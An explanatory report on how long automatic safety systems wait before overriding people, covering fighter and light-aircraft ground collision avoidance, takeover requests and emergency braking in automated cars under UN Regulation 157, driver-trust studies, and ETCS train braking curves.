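Bad data can also cause a mistaken activation. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports that nearly all the serious faults engineers first found in the military versions involved inaccurate, corrupted or missing terrain data. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored the study of how to bring the system to light aircraft, but the study's conclusions are not FAA policy.

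### The nuisance budget

To find out what pilots would regard as too early, engineers had them fly towards the ground at different dive and bank angles and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated how anxious they had felt as they began to pull up, which helped to identify recoveries they had started earlier or later than intended. Niedober and colleagues date the first test programme of this kind to 1997, by which time Sweden had joined the project.

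The tests showed that an acceptable recovery has to be timely and aggressive, using much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre. A timely recovery starts no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which an aggressive pull-up would clear the ground. The nuisance budget is this window of about 1.5 seconds, and a recovery that starts before it is a nuisance.

All the system's errors have to fit within this time margin. The computer's estimates of the aircraft's position, the height of the terrain and the path of the recovery are never exact, so it has to start the pull-up a little early to be safe. If the errors could add up to 2 seconds, any pull-up early enough to be safe would annoy pilots. More accurate maps and sensors let the system wait longer without adding to the risk.

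Published accounts differ on when the system acts. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues put the activation at 1.5 seconds. Burns told Air Force Magazine that pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from the ground, and that her team designed the system to activate with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of available reaction time. The most likely explanation is that 1.5 seconds is the earliest acceptable moment and the computer normally acts later.

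With so little time left, a pilot who has not already begun to pull up has little chance of recovering unaided. In the 30-degree dive in the table, a pilot with half a second left who takes a full second to notice the danger and start a 5 g pull-up will hit the ground. At 7 g the aircraft would lose about 400 feet instead of 600, which gains roughly another half second, but the pilot would still have only about a second to see the ground, roll level and pull.

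Waiting past the pilots' own limit also makes an unnecessary activation less likely. A pilot who is alert and has seen the ground will normally have pulled up by then, so a failure to pull up is good evidence that the pilot is unconscious or unaware of the danger. The delay serves much the same purpose as a veto window, because pilots can prevent the automatic recovery by pulling up first, without having to read a message or press a button.

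Waiting until the last second works because delay in a dive does almost no harm until the last moment when the aircraft can still recover, and is fatal after that. The best time to act is therefore just before that moment, with a margin for the computer's errors.

The 1.5-second limit comes from test pilots who were diving on purpose and knew they were about to pull up. Less experienced pilots might want to recover sooner, which would make the system seem even less intrusive to them. However, a pilot concentrating on a target might be willing to go lower than one thinking only about the ground.

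### What test pilots thought of it

Lyons, Koltai, Niedober and colleagues also studied whether pilots trusted the finished system. Fifteen experimental test pilots, aged 28 to 65, completed an online questionnaire and then gave interviews of 20 to 60 minutes. All had flown with Auto GCAS at least once, and they had worked with it for a median of two and a half years.

Lyons and colleagues found that pilots trusted Auto GCAS mainly because of its record of avoiding false alarms. The pilots also valued its reliability and liked that the recovery manoeuvre matched their training. According to Koltai and colleagues, pilots said that the system did not act sooner than they would have. This fits the idea that late timing builds trust, but the study had no comparison group that flew with an earlier-acting version.

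Other influences may explain part of the trust. Pilots told Koltai and colleagues that they had trusted Auto GCAS more even before flying with it because they respected its developers. They had also seen it work in tests. Ordinary squadron pilots have neither advantage, and some people in the Air Force were hostile to the idea. Koltai and colleagues report a belief that crashes into the ground "weed out the weak", since good pilots supposedly don't have them.

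The team also asked pilots and engineers for the highest level of automation they would be comfortable with on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. Eighty percent of the engineers and 65% of the pilots chose level 7, at which the computer acts and then informs the person. Inagaki placed the fighter system at level 6, which includes a chance to veto. The pilots' answers suggest that many would accept an automatic pull-up without a veto window. But they had an override and could switch the system off, so they may have felt they still had control. The published results do not show how much of their acceptance came from that feeling and how much came from trust in the system.

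Two arrow-shaped marks, or chevrons, warn the pilot by moving together on the display as the aircraft nears the point where the system will activate. The F-16 also gives an audible warning before the computer takes over. Unlike a countdown, the chevrons move according to how the pilot is flying. They close quickly in a fast, steep dive and move apart if the pilot starts to pull up. Pilots said this helped them anticipate what the system would do.

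Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots might use the same cue to fly closer to the ground. A pilot who would once have pulled up with 2 seconds to spare could learn to wait until the chevrons nearly touch. This would undermine the timing, because the engineers based the nuisance budget on how pilots flew without such a guide. If pilots routinely dived to within a second of the limit, not pulling up would no longer be good evidence that something was wrong. The system would then interrupt more pilots who were in control, and any error in the terrain map would be more dangerous.

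The interviews offer no evidence that Auto GCAS has led pilots to take more risks. An air force could check by using flight recordings to compare how much reaction time pilots left themselves in dives before and after they got the system. Counting crashes would be a poor test because Auto GCAS might prevent the crashes that riskier flying would otherwise cause.

### Saves, and crashes it could not prevent

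Lockheed Martin, the F-16's manufacturer, gives the highest published count in *Auto GCAS*, which reports 12 saves involving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Both counts are undated and may be several years old.

Lockheed Martin describes a case in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn and the aircraft fell towards the ground. Auto GCAS rolled it level and began to pull up, and the student then regained consciousness and pulled harder. No warning or veto window could have helped while the student was unconscious. The first pilot the system saved was conscious and diving to fire at a ground target. Air Force Magazine reports that this pilot also added to the automatic pull, reaching 7 g. The computer allows this, so pilots can still help after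 it takes control.

These saves are more convincing because the system acts so late. If a computer takes control 10 seconds before a crash, the pilot might well have recovered without it, but that is much less likely with half a second left. The two counts cover only successes, so they can't be turned into a success rate. The Air Force Research Laboratory also claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes of this type, but Lyons and colleagues describe 98% as a design figure based on past accidents.

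Auto GCAS cannot prevent some crashes. LeClair and colleagues give the example of an aircraft with its landing gear down. Lowering the gear can lock the system out so that it does not interfere with landings. The system also needs accurate navigation data and a working computer.

A crash in Taiwan shows how hard it can be to judge whether Auto GCAS would have helped. In January 2026, an F-16V disappeared off the island's east coast during a training flight. Taiwan's F-16Vs did not have the system yet. The Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) reports that the air force thought a computer failure could have been the cause. A former F-16 instructor pointed out that Auto GCAS takes data from the aircraft's mission computer and could not have worked if that computer had failed, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026).

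NOWnews also describes an incident a month earlier in which a Taiwanese pilot lost consciousness and fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet. Another pilot called him repeatedly over the radio until he woke and pulled up. If he had been in the 60-degree dive from the earlier table, he would still have had almost 6 seconds of available reaction time at 6,000 feet. Auto GCAS would not yet have acted, even though he had been unconscious for much of the fall, because it has no sensor for consciousness and responds only to the risk of hitting the ground.

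### How much earlier a light aircraft should act

Niedober and colleagues thought the 1.5-second limit would apply to every type of aircraft, because the calculation of the last possible moment already allows for how well each one can manoeuvre. LeClair and colleagues arrived at a much longer time for light aircraft. They fitted an experimental version to a small aircraft with a commercially available autopilot and flew it 53 times, for 61.3 hours in total.

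LeClair and colleagues use the time safety margin, the minimum time a pilot has in a planned dive to recognise a mistake and still recover. Strictly, the margin is a planning figure and the available reaction time is what the pilot actually has in flight, but they use the terms interchangeably. They take the following bands from US Air Force flight testing.

| Time safety margin | Assessment |
|---|---|
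| More than 8 s | Routine, low risk |
| 4 to 8 s | Risk not substantially higher |
| 2.5 to 4 s | Medium risk |
| 1.5 to 2.5 s | High risk |
| Less than 1.5 s | Only with a well-tested, trusted automatic recovery system |

High risk here means about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash. LeClair and colleagues warn that nobody has validated these probabilities statistically, and that the bands apply to attentive crews performing planned manoeuvres. They judge an automatic recovery with 4 to 10 seconds left acceptable for a civilian pilot who is disoriented and unaware of the danger.

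Civilian systems can activate earlier than fighter systems partly because civilian pilots rarely need to fly as close to the ground, so an earlier activation interrupts less of their normal flying. Civilian autopilots also pull up more gently, generally at less than 2 g. However, the 4-to-10-second range is based on limited flight tests and on comparisons with other systems, such as the five seconds that airline pilots have to respond to TCAS. It also overlaps with the time in which an attentive pilot could recover unaided, so the computer will sometimes take over from a pilot who was about to act. The fighter version largely avoids this by waiting.

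LeClair and colleagues suggest that the computer should take over only when it is less likely to hit the ground than an average pilot with the same time left. If 1 in 1,000 average pilots would crash from that position, the computer must fail less often than that. This rule sets the earliest moment at which automatic control improves safety, and avoiding nuisance activations is a reason to wait longer. Applying the rule would require a reliable estimate of how often pilots crash with 10, 5 or 2 seconds left, which the unvalidated bands do not provide.

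Existing standards for terrain warnings in light aircraft do not solve the problem, because they mix heights with times. In cruising flight, the equipment must warn early enough to leave 200 feet of clearance after a 3-second delay by the pilot. Ignoring the small height loss in the pull-up, the margin in seconds is

200 / (descent rate in feet per second) + 3.

This gives 9 seconds at a descent rate of 2,000 feet per minute but 51 seconds at 250 feet per minute. The equipment would therefore have to warn a pilot in a gentle descent almost a minute before a recovery became necessary. The standard also defines when equipment must not warn, but this part is too lenient, because every activation in the flight tests complied with it, including some that the test pilots considered a nuisance.

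The warning before an automatic recovery can also be a nuisance. LeClair and colleagues recommend a visual alert just before the system activates but no sound until the computer takes over, because a spoken warning would disturb pilots who were already about to turn or climb.

They also propose limits on mistakes. The chance that the system tries to avoid the ground and fails should be no more than 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. The limit for a fault that makes the system act when there is no danger and creates a risk of collision is 1 in 100,000 in cruising flight and 1 in 10,000 near an airport. In keeping with the principle of doing no harm, the cruising-flight limit for causing a danger is 100 times stricter than the limit for failing to prevent one.

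The limit on faults near airports is less reassuring. LeClair and colleagues quote an FAA estimate that light single-engine aircraft have about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in poor visibility. If every permitted fault caused a crash, the system could add about as many fatal accidents as already happen in those conditions. The design's safety therefore depends on pilots noticing a mistaken recovery and disconnecting it once it has started. LeClair and colleagues expect this to work well in clear daylight, even at fairly low altitude. In cloud, the pilot would have to compare several instruments to tell whether the ground was really there, while the aircraft was already manoeuvring.

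## Cars that brake or stop when the driver does not

A car, unlike an aircraft, can stop and wait for help. If an automated car reaches the limit of what it can handle and its driver does not respond, it can switch on its hazard lights and brake to a stop. Designers can therefore give a driver ten seconds or more, compared with the pilots' nuisance budget of about 1.5 seconds. Emergency braking leaves much less time, because the collision may be only two or three seconds away. Some of the evidence on takeover times is direct, but any conclusion about a veto is an inference from it.

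### Ten seconds, then a stop

An automated lane keeping system steers, accelerates and brakes on motorways and similar roads. While it is on, the driver can do something else, such as use the car's built-in screen. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the international rules for these systems. The United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties that apply the regulation, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom but not the United States. The original version limited the systems to 60 km/h, but the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

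The car must issue a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, whenever it can't continue. The reason may be a motorway exit that it knew about in advance, roadworks that it did not know about, bad weather or a fault. It must also issue one if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. Events then follow a fixed order:

1. The car shows a visual signal and adds a sound, a vibration or both. Its screens stop showing anything unrelated to driving.
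2. After 4 seconds at the latest, the warning becomes stronger and includes something the driver can feel, such as a brief jerk of the brakes.
3. If the driver has not taken over, the car begins to stop, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the request.
4. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared (m/s²). The driver can still take over until it has stopped.
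5. The system switches itself off, and the driver can't use it again until the next time they start the car.

This timed intervention gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond to the request before the car begins to stop. Losing the system for the rest of the trip also gives drivers a reason not to ignore the request. If the car or the lane keeping system has a severe failure, such as a loss of power, the car may begin to stop immediately. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a web page that tracks changes to the regulation, summarises four supplements adopted up to 2025, and none of the summaries mentions a change to the 10-second minimum.

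If the car has advance information about an obstacle to automated driving, it must request a takeover early enough that it can still stop before getting there. The table shows how early that is, assuming the car holds its speed for the full 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s².

| Speed | Distance covered in 10 s | Braking distance | Latest point for the request | Time from request to standstill |
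|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | about 200 m before | 14 s |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | about 375 m before | 17 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | about 525 m before | 19 s |

A car at 130 km/h is unlikely to detect an unexpected obstacle half a kilometre away, so the regulation can't rely on the driver to deal with one. The car must keep driving itself during the 10 seconds, and it must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed at which the system operates. In the terms of the rule for autonomous ships, the automation has to keep the vehicle safe for longer than the person needs to respond. The window can be long because the car remains in control throughout it.

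The danger of a missed request also depends on what the car does when the window runs out. Stopping in its own lane is a nuisance in a 60 km/h traffic jam but could cause a serious crash on a fast motorway. The regulation therefore allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the stopping manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. The car must normally wait 3 seconds after the manoeuvre begins before starting to change lanes, which gives drivers behind it some notice.

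### A driver who has passed out

The takeover request also checks whether the driver is conscious, but it may come late. The car monitors signs such as blinking, head movements and use of the controls, and it must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two of these signs have shown that the driver is available within the last 30 seconds. If they haven't, it warns the driver for up to 15 seconds before it has to issue the takeover request.

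Suppose a driver loses consciousness just after showing all the signs of being awake. If the car uses the longest times allowed for the first two stages and the shortest for the last, it will start to stop after

30 + 15 + 10 = 55 seconds.

At 130 km/h the car would cover about 2 km in those 55 seconds. Because it is still driving itself, the main harm is a delay in getting medical help. The same wait would be disastrous in a car that needed its driver to watch the road. A manufacturer can shorten the wait, since the system may classify the driver as unavailable at any time, but doing so too readily would keep interrupting drivers who were just sitting still.

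### From a fixed number to a safety case

Regulation 157 may become less important. A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), these rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a written argument that the car is safe), and monitoring of cars on the road. A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt lane keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they were already approved under the new rules.

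A safety case could be a better way to set the length of a window than a single number. A manufacturer could justify 6 seconds for a driver who is watching the road and 20 for one who has reclined the seat. But a safety case would be harder for an outsider to check, and a manufacturer that wanted fewer unwanted stops would have an incentive to find evidence for a longer wait.

The new rules may also not cover drivers who are not properly engaged when their time to take over runs out. On 1 October 2026, four countries and a European road safety group proposed a change, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, that would require the car to abandon the handover in that case and bring itself to a safe condition. Without this change, the automation might switch off while the person in the driver's seat is still not driving.

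### Two, five or eight seconds

In a driving-simulator study with 27 participants, the automation failed without warning 2, 5 or 8 seconds before the drivers reached a hazard. Few drivers with 2 seconds got past it safely, while most with 5 or 8 seconds did. Drivers in the 2-second group also rated the car less likeable.

This study comes close to the experiment that is missing for vetoes, because it varied how much notice drivers got in an emergency and recorded both the outcome and how much they liked the car. Liking is not the same as trust, however, and the drivers with 2 seconds may have disliked the car only because the short notice led to a bad experience on the road. If the groups were equal in size, each had only nine people, which is enough to show that 2 seconds is too short for most drivers but not whether 8 seconds is better than 5.

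Regulation 157 gives drivers 10 seconds partly because a regulator has to consider slow drivers as well as typical ones. With the invented response times from the worked example, which had a median of 6 seconds, about 85% of drivers would respond within 10 seconds, and the cars of the other 15% would start to stop. A driver who has been watching a film may also take longer than a volunteer who expects something to happen. But simulators may make people look slower than they are. Britten, Johns and colleagues (2023), in *Do you trust me?*, cite a comparison in which drivers responded to takeover requests faster in real traffic than in a simulator.

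### Why a request to act is harder to meet than a veto

A veto takes only a judgement and a button press. A driver who answers a takeover request must also put down whatever they are holding, find the wheel and pedals, choose a manoeuvre and carry it out.

A veto only has to arrive in time, but a driver can take over in time and still drive badly. A driver who grabs the wheel after 3 seconds, for example, may steer into the next lane without checking it. Britten and colleagues cite simulator studies in which drivers had to take over during an automatic manoeuvre in a critical situation. Drivers tended to leave their lane unsafely or hit the obstacle if the car was changing lanes, and to brake too hard or change lanes needlessly if it was braking. A window long enough for drivers to take hold of the wheel may therefore be too short for them to drive well.

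Regulation 157 partly addresses this problem by making it harder to take over by accident. During a takeover request, drivers can switch the system off by steering, or by braking or accelerating while they hold the wheel. Taking hold of the wheel is enough only if the car also confirms that they are attentive, which it can do by detecting a look at the road or the mirrors, or a head movement towards the driving task. These checks can catch someone who brushes the wheel while asleep, but a driver can look at the road without yet understanding what is on it.

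A driver who thinks the request is a false alarm also can't veto the stop and leave the car in charge, and must either take over or let the car stop. This makes sense if the car has lost a sensor it needs, because the driver's opinion won't restore it. But handling a mistaken request takes a driver much more effort than handling a mistaken announcement would take someone with a veto button. A veto window based on takeover experiments will therefore probably be too long if the person with the veto has been following events. Someone who hasn't been following must still work out what is going on, so having a veto instead of taking over saves them less time.

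### How trust uses up the time

Drivers may also respond late because they expect the car to handle the problem. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), a study from Chalmers University of Technology, examined this on a test track near Gothenburg. Each of the 76 participants sat behind the wheel of a Volvo that followed another car for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. Unlike the drivers covered by Regulation 157, they had to supervise the automation and intervene when necessary. The researchers had told them that the system had limits, for example with objects in the lane.

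At the end of the half hour, the car in front suddenly changed lanes and revealed a rubbish bag or an inflatable car about 3 seconds ahead. The object had been briefly visible from the top of a rise about 11 seconds before the participants would reach it. Their own car did not brake or warn them, and 21 of the 76 hit the object.

Afterwards, the participants rated how much they had trusted the automation to handle the situation. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 with high trust. Another 26 had low trust, and four were in between.

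| Median time before reaching the object | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise | 7.6 s | 7.3 s |
| Hands on the wheel, if not there already | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |
| Started steering | 1.1 s | 1.9 s |

The two groups noticed something unusual at about the same time, but the high-trust group waited longer to act. The object came fully into view about 2.5 seconds before the car reached it. The typical low-trust driver began to steer 0.6 seconds after the object was fully visible, and the typical high-trust driver began after 1.4 seconds. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 16 metres in that extra 0.8 seconds. About a third of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel, and nearly half never steered.

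All but one of the participants kept their eyes on the road for the final 2 seconds, so inattention in the last moments does not explain the crashes. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not help either. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to do so crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who did not have to. Pipkorn and colleagues think high-trust drivers let the object get closer because they were waiting for the car to react. In an earlier analysis of the same experiments, almost all the drivers who crashed said they had expected the automation to act.

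A longer window therefore helps some drivers more than others. An extra second is useful to someone who is still judging the situation. It may add very little for someone who has seen the obstacle and is waiting for the car to brake, because they will spend that second waiting too. Such a driver needs to know that the car will not act, which a takeover request makes clear. Pipkorn and colleagues expect that drivers would respond earlier if prompted, but they did not test this. If they are right, a clear request with 5 seconds left could help these drivers more than 8 seconds without one.

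The experiment can't show that trust caused the late responses, because the participants rated their trust after the event. Someone who had just hit an object might say "I trusted it completely" to explain or even excuse the crash. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite better evidence of a causal effect, an experiment in which Körber, Baseler and Bengler tried to raise or lower drivers' trust and found that high trust led to more collisions. The gap at Chalmers is also so large that chance alone is unlikely to explain why every crash was in the high-trust group.

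Pipkorn and colleagues recommend designs that keep trust low enough for drivers to respond properly but high enough for them to use the system. It is hard to see how a designer could hit that range for everyone, because the same 30 minutes of reliable driving left some people with high trust and others with low trust. High trust is dangerous with a takeover request whenever the car needs the driver and cannot stop safely by itself. With a veto, it is dangerous only when the action the machine announces is wrong, because a trusting person who does nothing gets a good result when the action is right.

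### Why emergency braking leaves no time for a veto

When a collision is imminent, Regulation 157 no longer has the car wait for the driver to respond. It defines an imminent collision risk as one that the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s², and it requires an emergency manoeuvre, with full braking if necessary. It requires only a visual signal to the driver, with no minimum time before the brakes come on. This is close to level 6.5 on the automation scale, at which the person knows about the action but has no real chance to veto it.

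Simple physics explains why. A car travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop at deceleration a. At a steady speed it would cover that distance in

t = v/(2a).

This is how many seconds before the collision the car must start braking, ignoring the short time the brakes need to build up force. The table compares braking at 5 m/s², the regulation's threshold for an emergency, with braking at 9 m/s², an assumed limit for good tyres on a dry road.

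| Speed | Emergency begins | Last moment for full braking | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 1.7 s before | 0.9 s before | 0.7 s |
| 100 km/h | 2.8 s before | 1.5 s before | 1.2 s |
| 130 km/h | 3.6 s before | 2.0 s before | 1.6 s |

A warning at the start of the emergency would therefore give the driver 0.7 to 1.6 seconds before the last moment the car could still stop. The two drivers who cancelled an automatic manoeuvre in the study by Britten and colleagues took 2.3 and 3.0 seconds to press the brake. If those times are at all typical, hardly any driver could judge the situation and cancel in time. An early warning can still be useful because it may prompt the driver to brake or steer, and train drivers also get warnings before automatic braking. But a designer should not count the warning as a chance for the driver to object.

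If a car at 60 km/h starts full braking a quarter of a second after the last moment at which it could still stop in time, it will hit the obstacle at about 31 km/h. If it starts half a second after that moment, it will hit at about 44 km/h. The first quarter-second of delay therefore adds more to the impact speed than the second. A countdown that let the driver veto the braking would do more harm than most vetoes could prevent if it delayed braking even slightly past that last moment.

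The regulation also limits the driver's control once emergency braking has started. The introduction to the United Nations text states that the driver can override the system at any time, but a later paragraph allows the car to delay switching the system off until the danger has passed. The car may also weaken or block any use of the controls that would cause a collision, such as steering into a vehicle alongside. These exceptions protect people when a frightened driver wrongly overrides the system. But if the sensors have mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, the driver may have to wait for the system to correct the error.

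A driver who takes over keeps some of this protection, because any separate automatic emergency braking must stay on when they switch off the lane keeping system. If they take control too hastily and head for the car in front, the car can still brake for them when they are least prepared to drive.

### Letting the car swerve

Britten and colleagues tested whether drivers want to stop an automatic manoeuvre once they feel it begin. The 36 participants, aged 30 to 75, each spent about two hours in an apparently self-driving Ford on public roads in Virginia. Because hidden controls would have been impossible to explain away, the researchers told participants that a second driver in the back seat could take control if necessary. In fact, that person steered the car throughout.

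The test took place on a closed track. The car was following another vehicle at 45 mph when a cardboard box appeared in the lane. For some participants the car braked to a stop, and for others it steered around the box. It gave no countdown, so people could interrupt the manoeuvre only after it had started, by pressing the brake or a cancel button.

Only two of the 34 people with usable video intervened, one in each group, and both did so safely. Eleven reached for the steering wheel, and nobody used the cancel button. Most participants were already looking towards the road when the manoeuvre began, but 12 were looking elsewhere.

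Britten and colleagues conclude that most participants trusted the system after only a couple of hours, but they did not measure trust. Participants relied on the system by not intervening, and they may have done so for reasons other than trust. Most importantly, a participant who felt the car swerve could reasonably leave the response to the second driver, a professional in the back seat who had a better view and another brake pedal. The researchers had also told participants that the track laps would let them experience all the manoeuvres the system could perform, which may have made a sudden swerve less alarming.

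Lack of time seems a weaker explanation here than for a short veto window. The manoeuvre began about 78 metres from the box, nearly 4 seconds away at that speed, and lasted 5 seconds or more. Britten and colleagues also give the gap as 1.5 seconds, but a car that close could not have stopped short of the box with the moderate braking they planned. Still, people who were looking away had to find out why the car was moving before they could decide whether to stop it.

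Drivers intervened more often in the simulator studies that Britten and colleagues cite. In one, between about 16% and 26% took over when the car braked hard for a vehicle that cut in. In another, more than half took over while the car was making the kind of stop that follows an unanswered takeover request. The higher of these rates probably differs from the result in Virginia, but the lower may not, because with two interventions among 34 people the true rate there could be as high as about 20%.

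Whether drivers can see a reason for the manoeuvre may explain much of that gap. A driver who sees a box in the road understands why the car is swerving, but one whose car stops on an open road because of a faulty sensor sees no reason for it and is more likely to think the car has made a mistake. If so, a designer who expects many wrong vetoes could try showing people the cause of the action before resorting to a longer wait. A driver could read "stopped vehicle ahead" in a second, but given an unexplained countdown might search the road for 10 seconds and then cancel out of unease.

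### Braking early or braking late

The last choice is when an emergency braking system should intervene. As with the fighter system, waiting gives most people who were about to act time to do so themselves, but a car that brakes later has less room to stop.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a group of cars comes within 2 seconds of hitting something 1,000 times over many years, and the driver is about to avoid the collision in 990 of those cases. With 1 second left, only 40 drivers have not yet reacted, and 10 of them are going to crash.

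| Braking starts | Crashes prevented | Unnecessary activations | Unnecessary activations per crash prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s before | 10 of 10 | 990 | 99 |
| 1 s before | 7 of 10 | 30 | about 4 |

With the later setting, three of the ten cars are assumed to have too little room to stop. Acting a second earlier prevents three more crashes but causes 960 more nuisance activations. On a busy road, sudden braking for no reason can cause rear-end collisions, which a designer has to weigh against the three crashes that the earlier setting prevents.

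The system's sensitivity can also change how closely drivers watch the road. *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020) reports an experiment in which 48 people drove through a simulated suburb with automatic emergency braking. Depending on the driver, the system missed hazards, worked perfectly, or braked for hazards that were not there. All the drivers later faced a failure that could have been fatal. Drivers with less sensitive systems were more vigilant and dealt with the failure better. Drivers did significantly worse with more automation, whichever kind of error the system made.

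The experiment varied how sensitive the braking was, not when it started. It still bears indirectly on timing, because a system that waits for stronger evidence will usually brake later and miss more hazards. In the invented example, drivers who know that the car sometimes fails to brake might avoid one or two of the three crashes that the later setting does not prevent. Drivers who have felt the car brake for every shadow might assume that it will brake for any real hazard. This harm would differ from the familiar one, where people learn to ignore false alarms, and it would strengthen the case for acting late.

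There are two reasons to treat this finding with caution. First, the drivers in the simulator met several errors in a short time, whereas a real driver may go for years without seeing an emergency braking system either work or fail. Any vigilance that a missed hazard produces could fade long before the next one. Second, the drivers in the experiment had to monitor the car. The experiment's summary calls this Level 3 automation, but Britten and colleagues use that term for cars whose drivers do not have to watch the road. A driver who is watching a film can't make up for a system that brakes too late, so a car that allows this has to brake early enough by itself, which means more nuisance activations unless it has better sensors.

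## Train protection: warning times and vigilance devices

Steel wheels have little grip on steel rails, so a fast train can need more than a kilometre to stop. A driver who waits to see the danger will often brake too late. The European Train Control System (ETCS), which is gradually replacing Europe's national train protection systems, therefore works backwards from the point where the train must stop to calculate when braking must begin. In a typical passenger train, the driver has about 13 seconds between the first signal to brake and the automatic emergency brake.

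During these 13 seconds, the driver can prevent the intervention by slowing the train, much as a fighter pilot can prevent an automatic recovery by pulling up first. The driver has no button for cancelling the intervention, so this is not a veto window, and trains provide only indirect evidence about vetoes. But the railways have worked out in unusual detail what is lost by giving a driver time to act.

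### Counting back from the stopping point

The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) explains the calculation, which the on-board computer repeats several times a second:

1. The computer works out how the train's speed would fall under emergency braking if the train were to stop just in time. This is the emergency braking curve.
2. It moves back from the curve to allow for errors in the measured speed and for the seconds the brakes need to reach full force. This gives the emergency brake intervention point, where the computer brakes whatever the driver is doing.
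3. On some trains, an earlier point triggers the ordinary service brake, so that the train seldom needs the harsher emergency brake.
4. Before the first automatic braking comes a warning sound.
5. Earlier still is the permitted speed point. A train that passes it without slowing is going too fast, and the driver has 4 seconds before the automatic braking starts.
6. The indication, which tells the driver to start braking, normally comes 9 seconds before the permitted speed point.

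The European Railway Agency's *ERA Braking curves tool handbook* (2024) gives the distances for a train that keeps running at 160 km/h. The times in the last column are the gaps divided by the train's speed, 44.4 metres per second.

| Point | Distance before the stopping point | Time until the next point |
|---|---|---|
| Indication | 1,745 m | 8.6 s |
| Permitted speed | 1,364 m | 2.0 s |
| Warning | 1,275 m | 2.0 s |
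| Service brake | 1,186 m | 2.0 s |
| Emergency brake | 1,098 m | – |

The first gap is slightly under 9 seconds, probably because the tool also allows for errors in the train's measured position. The train travels about 178 metres in the 4 seconds between the permitted speed and the service brake. A driver who has missed everything on the display has only 2 seconds after the sound to brake hard enough to prevent the intervention.

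Railways can leave out the service brake step, in which case the 4 seconds end with the emergency brake. Infrabel's *ETCS Full Supervision* (2017), which sets requirements for older ETCS equipment on Belgium's high-speed lines, makes this step optional and the other points compulsory. The Netherlands does not use the service brake step. Without it, a driver who brakes too late triggers the emergency brake, and frequent emergency braking can damage both train and track.

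### How much of the distance belongs to the driver

In another of the Agency's examples, a three-coach train runs at 160 km/h down a slope of 1 in 100. It gets its indication 2,107 metres before the point it must not pass.

| Part of the distance | Length |
|---|---|
| 9 seconds from the indication to the permitted speed point | 400 m |
| 4 seconds from there to the emergency brake | 178 m |
| Speed error and 3.5 seconds for the brakes to build up | 237 m |
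| Emergency braking, with safety margins | 1,291 m |

The driver's 13 seconds take up 27% of the total. Much of the rest is a margin for bad conditions. On dry, level track, this train's emergency brakes slow it at roughly 1.3 m/s², which would stop it in 760 metres. The Agency's calculation adds some 530 metres for the slope, wet rails and brakes that perform worse than usual. It assumes a braking force so low that, on dry rails, the brakes should fall short of it only once in 100 million emergency stops.

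The 4 seconds come with no such probability and don't need one, because even if one driver in ten takes longer, the computer applies the brakes and the train still stops in time. The driver's allowance is meant to keep the ride comfortable and avoid needless interventions. But in a car that can't stop safely by itself, a driver who responds slowly to a takeover request may crash.

Freight trains get a longer indication time because their brakes take longer to build up. The European Railway Agency sets it at 4 seconds plus 80% of the service brake's build-up time, which comes to 15.3 and 19.7 seconds in its two freight examples. The extra seconds don't give the driver more time to think. A designer who copied the 19.7 seconds into a system with fast brakes would be giving people about 15 seconds they didn't need.

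### The price of five more seconds

Allowing the driver more time moves every indication further from the stopping point. For a train at full speed, that distance is a major part of the headway, the minimum gap between trains that lets the second one run without slowing down. Each extra second of driver time lengthens the distance by one second's travel, so it adds one second to the headway.

Suppose trains can follow each other every 120 seconds, which allows 30 an hour. If each driver got 5 more seconds, the gap would grow to 125 seconds and the line would lose about one train an hour. If drivers got a full minute instead of 13 seconds, the gap would grow to 167 seconds and the line could carry fewer than 22 trains an hour. A busy railway would lose this capacity all day, whether or not any driver needed the extra time.

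On a line with fixed signals beside the track, extra time means lower speeds instead. Every train has to start braking at the same warning signal, so a train that needs more distance must approach it more slowly. If the three-coach train in the example had to fit 5 more seconds into the same 2,107 metres, its top speed would fall from 160 to about 150 km/h.

### Drivers who brake before they have to

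Dutch drivers seem to brake earlier than the system requires. If the curves were too cautious, one would expect drivers to resent them and brake as late as allowed. *Defining and Evaluating the Comfort Braking Curve in European Train Control System*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology (Saoulidis, 2025), describes a simulator experiment in which drivers drove normally, drove as if they were late, or followed the permitted speed under a strict or relaxed instruction. They kept a margin below the permitted speed. Under the strict instruction they came close to it, but they could not keep this up.

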